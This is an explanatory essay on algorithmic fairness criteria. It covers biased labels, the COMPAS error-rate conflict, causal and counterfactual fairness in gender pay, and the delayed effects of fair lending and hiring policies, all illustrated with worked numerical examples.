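Demographic parity recovers the best model in this example, since that model promotes 500 of each gender. Blum and Stangl still judge parity inadequate. In their counterexample, qualified people are missing from the data rather than mislabelled. If half of the 500 qualified women had never entered the records, a perfect model would select 250 of the remaining 750 women, or a third, compared with half of the men. This would violate demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity and equalised odds.

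One could also correct the data by giving extra weight to the women recorded as senior. In the example, each of them would count as 2.33 people, so that the 300 balance the 700 other women, just as the 500 senior men balance the 500 other men. This also recovers the best model, but Blum and Stangl show that it can fail if people are missing from the data as well.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The two groups must have the same share of qualified people and be equally predictable, the data must be plentiful, and the managers' mistakes must be random among qualified women. In the original senior-grade case, the model could distinguish the 300 promoted women from the 200 overlooked ones, which could happen if, for example, the managers had overlooked women with career breaks. Equal opportunity then doesn't help, because a model that reproduces the records perfectly already satisfies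 it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any distribution of data and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust.

The assumption that equal shares are qualified is the "we're all equal" worldview again. If the records were right and only 300 women were qualified, the constrained model would still promote 500 women, 260 of them unqualified. It would make 320 mistakes about women, compared with 300 for the model that promotes none. The constraint therefore prevents 300 mistakes if the records are biased and adds 20 if they are accurate. In this example, an employer who doesn't know whether the records are biased has good reason to use the constraint, unless wrongly promoting somebody is much worse than wrongly passing somebody over.

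### COMPAS and the conflict between criteria

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica studied COMPAS, a program that rates American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. They found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

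Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among defendants rated high risk, about the same share of each race reoffended. Other researchers showed that the scores were also calibrated. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) analysed the same records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and explained how both sides' figures could be correct.

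Her explanation uses precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of the people a model selects who have the outcome. If a calibrated model has only two possible scores, high and low, its precision must be the same for each group. With more scores, a calibrated model's precision can differ between groups, but COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had roughly equal precision across groups.

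The senior-grade model shows how precision limits the error rates. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* are qualified. If the model's miss rate is *m*, it correctly promotes *pN*(1 − *m*) of them. With precision *q*, every correct promotion comes with (1 − *q*)/*q* wrong ones. To get the false positive rate, divide the wrong promotions by the (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people, which gives

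false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose the base rate is 50% among 1,000 men and 30% among 1,000 women, and the model has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% for both groups. It promotes 400 of the 500 qualified men and 100 of the 500 unqualified men, so the false positive rate for men is 20%. It promotes 240 of the 300 qualified women and 60 of the 700 unqualified women, so the false positive rate for women is 8.6%. While the base rates differ, precision, miss rate and false positive rate cannot all be equal for men and women unless the model's promotions are all correct or all wrong.

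The firm has to choose which figure to give up:

| | Precision | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Women, with men's precision and miss rate | 80% | 20% | 8.6% |
| Women, with men's miss rate and false positive rate | 63% | 20% | 20% |

The model could also try to keep precision and false positive rates equal and let the miss rates differ. But to give women a 20% false positive rate at 80% precision, it would have to promote 560 qualified women, and there are only 300. It could reduce the men's false positive rate to 8.6%, but it would then miss 66% of the qualified men.

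In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. With equal precision and equal miss rates, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high as that of white defendants ((0.51/0.49) ÷ (0.39/0.61)). The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova calculates that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate at the same precision would have meant missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let precision differ between the groups.

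The identity is arithmetic, so a better algorithm can't avoid it. But it uses recorded base rates, which may be wrong. If 500 women are qualified and the records show 300, the conflict comes from the records, and correcting them removes it. The COMPAS data have the same weakness, since they can include only crimes the authorities knew about. Chouldechova notes that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures she used, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the 12-percentage-point gap in base rates could also be wrong.

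### Are error rates worth equalising?

Some critics think the conflict matters less than it seems, because the criteria on at least one side are poor measures of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this objection with diabetes screening, using health survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they screen 81% of Asian and 69% of white patients, which violates demographic parity. Among people without diabetes, they screen 79% and 67%, so the false positive rates differ too.

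Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. This would make both groups worse off, because some Asian patients at real risk would miss a useful test and some white patients would have one they did not need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient violates both criteria.

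An error rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the model treats them. In the example with 80% precision, the model wrongly promoted 60 of the 700 unqualified women. If 500 more women with no relevant experience applied and the model correctly turned them all down, the women's false positive rate would fall from 8.6% to 5%, even though the model's decisions about the other applicants would not change. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because error rates average over everyone in the group, including people far from the cut-off, whereas discrimination usually means applying a different standard to people close to it.

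Corbett-Davies and colleagues also simulated a college with places for a quarter of its applicants. They imposed five criteria that take cause and effect into account, including a causal version of equalised odds. In each case, the college could have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared if it had ignored the criterion and pursued those two aims directly.

Calibration has also been criticised. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in riskier areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel instead propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using gender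 or race if they help, and applying the same threshold to everyone, based on costs and benefits. For instance, if early treatment is worth 50 times what a test costs, doctors should screen anyone with a risk of at least 2%.

This argument is persuasive for diabetes, where a blood test can establish who has the disease. It is much less persuasive for the senior grade, because a common threshold is fair only if the risk estimates are right, and a model trained on the managers' decisions underestimates the women. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that label bias has no easy solution and recommend choosing outcomes less prone to it, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences. Blum and Stangl's theorem is a partial answer, since it identifies biased data for which an error-rate constraint makes decisions more accurate.

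Chouldechova's work suggests another reply, that false positives do more harm in some settings than in others. A wrong high-risk rating can put someone in jail, which is much worse than an unnecessary blood test. If defendants rated high risk are held for 30 days and the rest go free, a difference of 20 percentage points in false positive rates means that people in one group who would not have reoffended spend an average of six more days in jail (0.2 × 30) than their counterparts in the other group. Inframarginality may explain the difference in rates, but those people still spend the extra days in jail. A court could reduce this harm without setting a different threshold for each race, by detaining fewer people or by helping high-risk defendants instead of jailing them.

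Hardt and colleagues argue that error-rate criteria give firms an incentive to collect better information. When a firm predicts women's performance poorly, the harm usually falls on qualified women, who miss promotions. Under equalised odds the firm loses out too, because it can't benefit from accurate predictions about men until its predictions about women are equally good. However, a firm could also comply by making its decisions about men worse, which would help nobody.

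Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. Any criterion that uses only gender, the label and the prediction cannot distinguish two situations in which those figures match, even if their causes differ so much that most people would call one fair and the other unfair. For example, the figures could be identical for a firm where women chose a different career path and a firm that kept them off that path.

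## Which effects of gender may count

A fair firm and an unfair one can have identical records, so telling them apart requires knowing why women earn less at each. Some fairness criteria therefore start from a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first would change the second.

In a simple diagram of what affects pay, one arrow runs straight from gender to pay. This arrow represents the direct effect of gender, as when an employer offers a woman less than a man for the same job. Three longer routes represent indirect effects, which run from gender to pay through occupation, working hours or career breaks. Real diagrams have more arrows, since a career break can also lead to a change of occupation.

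Nabi and Shpitser (2017) note in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* that chance determines a child's sex at conception. Family background therefore can't easily explain why men and women earn different amounts on average. The dispute is mostly about which of the ways gender affects earnings are unfair.

### What an adjusted pay gap leaves out

An analyst who adjusts the pay gap for occupation and reports the remainder as discrimination assumes that gender's effect on pay through occupation is not discriminatory. The Economic Policy Institute objects that a woman's occupation already reflects years of schooling, mentors' advice, family expectations and firms' hiring practices, any of which may involve discrimination.

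In Germany, women earned 16% less per hour than men in 2025, and about 6% less than men with comparable jobs, qualifications and work histories, according to IAB's *Gender Pay Gap*. The Star's *Women are being paid less than men in Germany* (2026) reports that the national statistics office considers the 6% an upper limit on pay discrimination by employers, partly because the data lack details of career breaks. But this limit covers only unequal pay for comparable people, and an employer who never promotes women contributes to the other 10 percentage points.

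Adjusting for occupation can even hide unequal pay within a job. A set of lecture slides, *Discrimination*, describes how this happens when discrimination and ability both affect who gets into an occupation. Suppose half of all men and half of all women produce 120, and the rest produce 100. A firm gives senior jobs to men regardless of how much they produce, but only to women who produce 120. It pays men what they produce and women 10 less than they produce. Senior men earn 110 on average, and so do senior women (120 − 10). The pay gap adjusted for occupation is zero, although every woman earns 10 less than an equally productive man.

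More sophisticated statistics do not determine which factors researchers should adjust for. *Evaluating Gender Wage Inequality in Academia using Causal Inference Methods* (2025) applied four methods to academics' pay and found gender gaps of 6.0% to 6.6% after adjusting for institution, discipline and productivity. These similar results suggest that the choice of method matters little. But adjusting for productivity means accepting it as a legitimate reason for lower pay, even if women were less productive because their departments gave them less time for research.

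### Changing gender in the model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that counts every route. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, according to a stated causal model. For a woman with records *x*, this means

P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←w</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = w) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←m</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = w)

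for every possible prediction *y*. Here *U* stands for her unobserved traits, and the subscript gives the gender assigned to her in the model. Suppose the causal model is that a manager's rating equals a person's skill, minus 15 for a woman. An auditor can test a firm's pay rule on a woman with a rating of 85 in three steps:

1. **Infer her unobserved traits.** Her rating is 85, so her skill must be 100.
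2. **Change her gender in the model.** She becomes a man whose skill is still 100.
3. **Recompute the prediction.** As a man she would have a rating of 100. A firm that pays people according to their ratings would pay her 85 as a woman and 100 as a man, so its rule fails. A rule based on skill would pay her 100 either way and passes.

Merely editing the gender column would miss the problem, because her rating would stay at 85.

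Leaving the protected attribute out of a model can make it violate the criterion. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows the colour of each driver's car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. A model that uses only colour therefore overcharges people of that race. A linear model that also uses race can correct for their preference and estimate how aggressive each driver is likely to be.

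The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only facts that gender does not affect. In the pay diagram, this rules out occupation, hours and career breaks, which leaves very little to predict from. Developers therefore usually have to estimate unobserved traits.

Kusner and colleagues did this with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, and assumed that race and sex had affected all three. One fair model inferred a hidden trait, "knowledge", that influences all the results. The other used the difference between each student's results and those expected from the student's race and sex.

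| Model | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Differences from expected results | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% and 6% larger than those of the model that used everything. This probably overstates the loss of accuracy, because the researchers measured error against first-year grades they believed were biased.

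They also checked the two ordinary models by changing students' race or sex in the causal model. The predictions shifted with race but hardly with sex, because sex had little effect on the scores. This check assumed that their causal model was correct.

The model based on differences in effect compares students with others of the same race and sex, so each group gets roughly the same average prediction, much as under demographic parity. If worse schools had left one group less prepared, its predictions would not reflect that. Leaving out the difference may be right for admissions, but a law school deciding who needs extra teaching would want to know about it.

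### Forbidding only some routes

A US appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser read this as a question about the direct effect of gender, which is the effect of changing the applicant's gender while keeping the qualifications she has as a woman.

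A path-specific criterion forbids gender from affecting a decision along some causal routes and permits it along others. A construction firm, for example, might permit gender to affect hiring through a strength test but not through an applicant's number of children. The same strength test would be unacceptable for hiring accountants. Counterfactual fairness is the special case that forbids every route, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains.

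Suppose that 5 points of the 15-point gap in the pay example are direct and 10 run through occupation. The better job pays men 110 and the other pays them 60, while women get 5 less in each. The better job employs 80% of men and 60% of women, so men average 100 and women 85. Let *Y*(m, *O*(w)) be what a woman would earn if employers paid her as a man but she kept her present occupation. Its average is 90 (0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 60), which divides the gap in two:

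direct effect = 90 − 85 = 5

effect through occupation = 100 − 90 = 10

| | Women in the better job | Women in the other job | Women's average | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 105 | 55 | 85 | 15 |
| Direct route forbidden, occupation permitted | 110 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Every route forbidden (counterfactual fairness) | 110 | 85 | 100 | 0 |

In this case, forbidding only the direct route has the same result as requiring parity within permitted variables when occupation is one of them. Under either rule, women get the same pay as men in the same job.

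Forbidding every effect of gender requires guessing where each woman would have worked if she were a man. The lower-paid job employs 40% of women but 20% of men. If being a man would never have put a woman in a worse job, half of the women in that job would have held the better-paid one. The records don't show which half, so the model assigns all of them 85, midway between 110 and 60.

Men doing the same job would still get 60 and would have an obvious complaint. The firm would do better to open the higher-paid job to women. A causal diagram helps here because it shows where the gap arises. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that such diagrams can guide action well before the final decision.

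A well-known dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley depends on a similar choice. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) examined data on 4,526 applicants, with 45.5% of men and 30.4% of women admitted. The difference came from women applying to departments that admitted fewer people, and they regard this as fair. But *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, quotes an earlier analysis that concluded that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. An admissions committee might reasonably allow gender to affect admission through department choice, while a government deciding how many places to fund in each field might not.

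### Removing a forbidden effect from the data

Forbidding some effects of gender can make predictions much less accurate. Nabi and Shpitser used American census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They forbade the direct effect of gender and any effect through marital status. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status had been what they would be for a man. Removing nearly all of this effect cut accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping gender from the model kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the forbidden effect.

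Much of the loss came from discarding information, because their method replaces whatever the forbidden route has affected with an average. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct each person's own value. Suppose career breaks reduce women's experience by two years on average, and a firm considers this route unfair. Chiappa and Gillam's method would treat a woman with eight years of experience as having ten, and a woman with three as having five, so the firm could still tell them apart. It would also add two years for a woman who never took a break.

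On the same census data, their method reached about 79% accuracy at one stage of training, compared with 83% without the correction. With further training, its accuracy fell to 74%, which they describe as no better than a dummy classifier. By that standard, the earlier method's 72% was also useless for predicting recorded income, though recorded income may itself reflect unfair treatment.

### Can anyone check the causal model?

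Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations behind a counterfactual are generally impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable. In the two-job case, the same records also fit an odder model, in which every woman in the lower-paid job would have held the better-paid one as a man, while a third of the women in the better-paid job would have held the lower-paid one. Counterfactually fair pay would then be 110 for women in the lower-paid job and about 93 for women in the better-paid job. This model is far-fetched, but payroll records could not rule it out, because nobody appears in them as both a man and a woman.

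The arrows in a causal diagram are also uncertain. Ten variables allow about 4 quintillion diagrams, so researchers often use an algorithm to propose one from the data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of these algorithms on the census data. The first found a direct effect of sex on salary, as well as routes through marital status, working hours and other variables. The second produced a diagram with far fewer arrows, which kept the direct effect of sex but had no route from race to salary. In the third, the only route with a fully settled direction ran from marital status to salary. A firm that chose its algorithm after seeing the results could pick the diagram that suited it best.

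But an auditor may not need the whole diagram. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) tested income models against many plausible diagrams instead of one. With no restrictions on the arrows, the audit suggested no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. When they ruled out anything causing a person's age, native country, race or sex, the audit found with high confidence that the models were unfair to women. This is encouraging because hardly anyone would dispute these restrictions, such as the assumption that education doesn't determine a person's sex.

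Results based on a wrong causal assumption can look as certain as results based on a correct one. Valério and colleagues used invented data to test a model that rejected some members of one group. When they assumed only that group membership came before the other variables, they estimated that 58% of those rejected would have been accepted as members of the other group. When they instead assumed that one particular variable had no direct effect on another, the estimate was 0.4%. Their method also assumes no hidden common causes, which is doubtful for pay.

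*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) needs a less detailed diagram because it works with groups of variables, and the relationships between groups are easier to infer reliably than every individual arrow. This makes the criteria more practical, but somebody still has to decide which routes are fair.

### What it means to change someone's gender

Another objection is that "the same woman, but a man" may not describe anybody. If she had been born a boy, she might have had different friends, schooling and ambitions, and it is unclear what would make that man the same person. Some philosophers deny that race or sex can be a cause.

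Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's sex is shorthand for many specific changes, some of which are possible in practice. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application, as they do when auditing chatbots' pay advice. This answers the objection for the direct effect, since a name changes what an employer believes about an applicant. It doesn't help much with effects that operate through occupation, because changing the name on a CV doesn't change the applicant's education or work history. Auditors can therefore test the direct effect with far fewer assumptions than counterfactual fairness requires.

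### One gap, opposite verdicts

People can agree on every number and still disagree about fairness. In the two-job case, one person might draw a diagram in which gender affects occupation through women's preferences, while another might draw one in which employers steer women away from the better job. The payroll data fit both diagrams, but the first person would ask the firm to remove 5 points of the pay gap, and the second would ask it to remove all 15.

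*A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) shows that the same diagram can lead to opposite remedies. People who trust the data on qualifications will see using gender to help women as reverse discrimination, while people who don't will see leaving gender out as covert discrimination.

Defenders of causal criteria answer that these judgements are unavoidable and that a diagram makes them visible. This is an advantage over an adjusted pay gap, where a list of control variables can hide the same judgements. Zanna and colleagues propose a "Causal Card" to accompany each audit. It would record the diagrams considered, what they omit, whether the finding holds across them, and what the organisation did as a result. It would also stop a firm from reporting "we found no route from race to pay" as "race does not affect pay". They have illustrated the card only on the census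 data, so nobody knows yet whether it would restrain a firm that wanted a favourable verdict.

People can act on a disparity without agreeing on whether it is discrimination. Women driving for Uber earned 7% less per hour than men, and one study traced the gap to where people drove, how much experience they had and how fast they went. Its researchers, who included current and former Uber employees, considered none of these discrimination. *A broader view of discrimination* argues that all three could be, since women may avoid unsafe areas where they could earn more, leave the platform because of harassment and so gain less experience, or get lower ratings than men for driving aggressively. Either way, Uber could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed and teach newcomers what experienced drivers know.

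## What fairness criteria do when decisions repeat

A fairness criterion applies to one set of decisions at a time. If those decisions affect people's later circumstances, a firm that satisfies the criterion this year may face a wider gap between groups next year. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies this possibility in lending, where a loan can raise or lower a borrower's credit score.

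### A loan that lowers the borrower's score

In their model, people belong to one of two groups, and a higher credit score means a better chance of repaying. The lender sets a minimum score for each group. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and the scores of people the lender turns away stay the same. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is

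75*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

Someone with an 80% chance of repaying a loan gains 30 points on average (60 − 30). Someone with a 60% chance loses 15 on average (45 − 60), so a loan is worse than a refusal. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance of repaying.

The lender has a break-even point too. In one of the paper's settings, it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes money on average only when lending to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. When the chance of repayment is between 67% and 80%, a loan raises the borrower's score on average but loses the lender money.

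The change in a group's mean score is

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*)

where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, τ(*x*) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the expected change in a borrower's score. The sum runs over all scores.

Take an invented case with 1,000 people in the disadvantaged group and 10,000 in the advantaged one. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 4:

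| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Lender's expected profit | Share of disadvantaged group | Share of advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 20% | −105 | −3.0 | 55% | 20% |

Without any criterion, the lender serves only the people in the top row. Under each criterion, it chooses the most profitable policy that complies:

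| Policy | Disadvantaged people who get loans | Change in their mean score | Change in advantaged group's mean | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 20% | +10.5 | +31.5 | 21.0 |
| Equal true positive rates | 44% | +12.3 | +31.5 | 19.2 |
| Equal selection rates | 60% | −3.4 | +31.5 | 34.9 |

Under equal selection rates (demographic parity), the lender makes 150 loans to people with a 20% chance of repaying, and their losses outweigh everyone else's gains. Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) help slightly, because the extra loans go to people in the middle row. The gap still grows under all three policies because the advantaged group has more people who benefit from a loan.

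The relative size of the groups also matters. With ten advantaged customers for each disadvantaged one, the lender would rather make bad loans to the small group than turn away good customers in the large one. If the ratio were four to one, it would lend to 45% of each group. The disadvantaged group's mean would rise by 12.4 points, and the gap would grow by 11.3 points.

### What Liu and colleagues proved

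An unconstrained lender never lowers a group's mean score if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. Liu and colleagues consider this condition realistic because a lender risks the whole loan to earn only the interest. Such a lender can still widen the gap between groups, as the example shows.

Requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise the disadvantaged group's mean score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and neither criterion is always better than the other. Harm is more likely when the group is small. Under equal selection rates, the disadvantaged group never receives fewer loans than it would from an unconstrained lender. It can receive fewer under equal true positive rates if the group is so unequal internally that most of its members who would repay already have high scores. An unconstrained lender would then already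 lend to a larger share of those who would repay in this group than in the advantaged group, so a lender may equalize the rates by lending to fewer people in the disadvantaged group.

Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered Black people's mean score, while equal true positive rates had about the same effect as no criterion. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the mean, because the lender was already so cautious that it could lend more without harming people. The scores and default rates were real, but the study assumed that repaying a loan raised a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, so it does not show what happened to actual borrowers.

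The criteria do better when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. Suppose the 250 people in the middle row have a 90% chance of repaying, but the lender's records understate it. Without a criterion, the lender still turns them away, and the group gains 10.5 points. Equal selection rates now raise the mean by 7.9 instead of lowering it by 3.4, and equal true positive rates, still calculated from the faulty records, raise it by 23.2. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, underestimating a group leads to too few loans for it, which leaves more room for a criterion to help.

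Their model covers a single round of lending, and they argue that over longer periods other economic changes might matter more than the lender's policy. The model also treats refusal as harmless, which favours cautious lending. If a refusal lowered the borrower's score by 30 points, the borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would be better off with the loan, losing 15 points on average instead of 30. A credit score is also only part of a person's welfare. Someone who borrows to buy a car and drives it to work may be glad of the loan even if their score falls.

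### Temporary parity with lasting effects

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) reached a much more hopeful conclusion about equal selection rates. In its model, workers compete for entry-level jobs and later move into a permanent labour market. Firms must hire the same share of each group at entry level but can afterwards hire whoever has the best record.

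Before looking for work, people decide how much to invest in education. Investing is easier for people with more ability and for members of a group with a good reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done well at work. Hu and Chen include it because people in higher-standing groups have better access to resources. Both groups have the same distribution of ability.

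An example with invented numbers shows why the groups converge. Suppose a group's reputation is the share of its members doing well at work, which starts at 30% for the first group and 10% for the second. Firms give entry-level jobs to 40% of each group, and the share of these entrants who succeed is 50% plus half the group's reputation. In the first group, 65% of entrants succeed, so its reputation falls to 26% (0.40 × 0.65). In the second, 55% succeed, so its reputation rises to 22% (0.40 × 0.55). A generation later the reputations are 25.2% and 24.4%, and both eventually settle at 25%. If firms instead kept hiring 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, the reputations would settle at 33% and 18%.

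Hu and Chen prove that under the entry-level rule the market has a single stable outcome, in which equal shares of both groups do well. Firms then hire the groups equally even without the rule, so it can end. If skilled workers are scarce enough to keep wages at their maximum, this outcome also makes some people better off and nobody worse off than the outcome of group-blind hiring. But that comparison covers only the end states. In the numbers above, the stronger group does worse during the transition, and some of its members might reasonably object.

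In Coate and Loury's model, where employers see only an imperfect test result, quotas can weaken the incentive to train. In Hu and Chen's model, firms can see how much each applicant has invested, so nobody gets an entry-level job without investing.

The lending and hiring models give different results for parity because they assume opportunities have different effects. In Liu and colleagues' model, each applicant's chance of success is fixed in advance, and failure hurts the applicant twice as much as success helps. In Hu and Chen's model, one worker's success makes education cheaper for the next generation of the group, and the benefits have time to build up. Hu and Chen also assume that the groups are equally able, whereas Liu and colleagues start from groups with different chances of repaying.

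Which model fits better depends on the decision. The danger Liu and colleagues describe hardly arises in the basic pay example, because paying a woman 100 instead of 85 for the same work carries no risk like defaulting on a loan. Promoting her to a senior job she has not been trained for is more like a risky loan, because a public failure could set back her career. A trainee post is closer to Hu and Chen's entry-level job.

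### When the fairer policy also pays

A lender that lends a little beyond its break-even point may do better in the long run. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied a lender that divides weight between its own losses and fairness. In one version, fairness means keeping down the higher of the two groups' refusal rates, and giving fairness more weight never reduces lending to either group.

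A lender that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment expects to lose 0.05 on a loan to an applicant with a 79% chance (0.79 − 4 × 0.21). But if repaying that loan raises the applicant's chance to 84%, a second loan has an expected profit of 0.20. The lender can refuse the second loan if the applicant defaults on the first, so the expected profit from the second round is 0.16 (0.79 × 0.20), which more than covers the expected loss from the first.

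Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if refusals cost the lender nothing and repayment improves people's prospects, some fairer policy is always better than ignoring fairness. After people's scores have changed, it leaves the lender, the worse-off group, or both better off, and neither worse off. The comparison leaves out the lender's losses in the first round, so the fairer policy may still cost money overall.

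This is consistent with the warning about too many loans. With the gains and penalties that Liu and colleagues used, lending to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying raises their expected scores, and lending to people below that range lowers theirs. The theorem concerns small steps below the lender's break-even point. If fairness means equal refusal rates, the lender may comply partly by refusing more of the advantaged group, so the result also requires its gains on one group to exceed its losses on the other.

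The same US credit data gave similar results. Policies that put little weight on fairness did worse than fairer ones. Avoiding this required more weight on fairness when repayment raised scores more relative to how much default lowered them.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender can appear to gain when borrowers do badly. Suppose the lender judges its performance by how often its predictions are wrong, including when it refuses somebody who would have repaid. A borrower who defaults and becomes very unlikely to repay is now easy to classify, so the lender's error rate falls. A fairness measure that counts only refusals of people who would have repaid can also improve when applicants do badly, because refused applicants who are pushed further into difficulty drop out of the count.

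### Putting the later effect into the constraint

A lender could also aim directly at the later effect. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's mean score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. Without that limit, the best policy in the invented lending case is to lend to everyone in the top two rows. The 250 extra loans would cost the lender 125 in expected profit, so a lender willing to give up only 50 could make 100 of them. This approach requires a reliable estimate of how a loan affects people at each score, which few lenders have.

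Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replace that estimate with records of what happened later. Their method, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), needs data on past applicants, the decisions an earlier model led to, and a later outcome such as each person's savings rate two years on. It works in three steps:

1. **Train a candidate.** ELF uses part of the data to train a new model.
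2. **Estimate its later effect.** On the rest of the data, ELF gives more weight to outcomes that followed predictions the new model would make more often, and less weight to the others.
3. **Accept or refuse.** ELF returns the model only if it can be confident that the later effect meets the chosen standard. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

For example, suppose the old model approved half of a certain kind of applicant at random. Those it approved later saved 8% of their income, and those it refused saved 4%, for an average of 6%. A new model would approve 75% of the same applicants. ELF multiplies the approved group's outcomes by 1.5 (0.75/0.5) and the refused group's by 0.5 (0.25/0.5), and estimates average savings of 7%. If the old model had never approved such people, there would be no outcomes from approval to reweight, which is the selective labels problem again.

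Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The model predicted who would find a full-time job, and it was required to leave neither Black nor white youths worse off later than under the existing model. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke this requirement. Three established methods, set to enforce criteria such as demographic parity and equalised odds, never met it for both races. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate and the others over 90%, but the difference shrank with more data.

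The test favoured ELF. The records were real, but the researchers invented the later effect, using a formula in which it rose whenever the model made a favourable prediction. To pass, a model had to give each race at least as many favourable predictions as before, which the competing methods weren't designed to do. The standard also doesn't require the gap between groups to shrink, because one group could pull ahead while neither did worse than before.

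ELF's guarantee holds only if the world stays the same between when the data is collected and when the model is used. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward for long-term effects, since a firm that wants to know how people fare after ten years has to rely on decisions from ten years ago.

Later work tries to relax these requirements. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) studies how decisions affect people's qualifications over time, and finds that a short-term criterion called benefit fairness need not conflict with long-term fairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses selective labels when a lender's decisions also change who applies later. It notes that earlier methods for incomplete outcomes typically assumed that decisions do not affect future applicants.

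### Judging decisions by their effect on welfare

The economist Maximilian Kasy would go further and stop treating fairness criteria as the goal. In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most of them protect the decision-maker's interests instead of those of disadvantaged people. He imagines a company that uses an algorithm to promote whoever will contribute most to profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, which would limit their availability outside normal hours. An economist who reviews the system finds no discrimination, because it maximises profit as intended.

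Equalised odds is bias-preserving, so an employer that hired exactly the profitable applicants would satisfy it, however unequal the result. Kasy proves that the closer a firm comes to perfect profit-seeking, the closer it comes to meeting several of the standard criteria. But real firms are often far from that ideal, for reasons Kasy lists, including bad measures of productivity, selective labels and small samples. In such cases the criteria can still restrain a firm that is trying to maximise profit.

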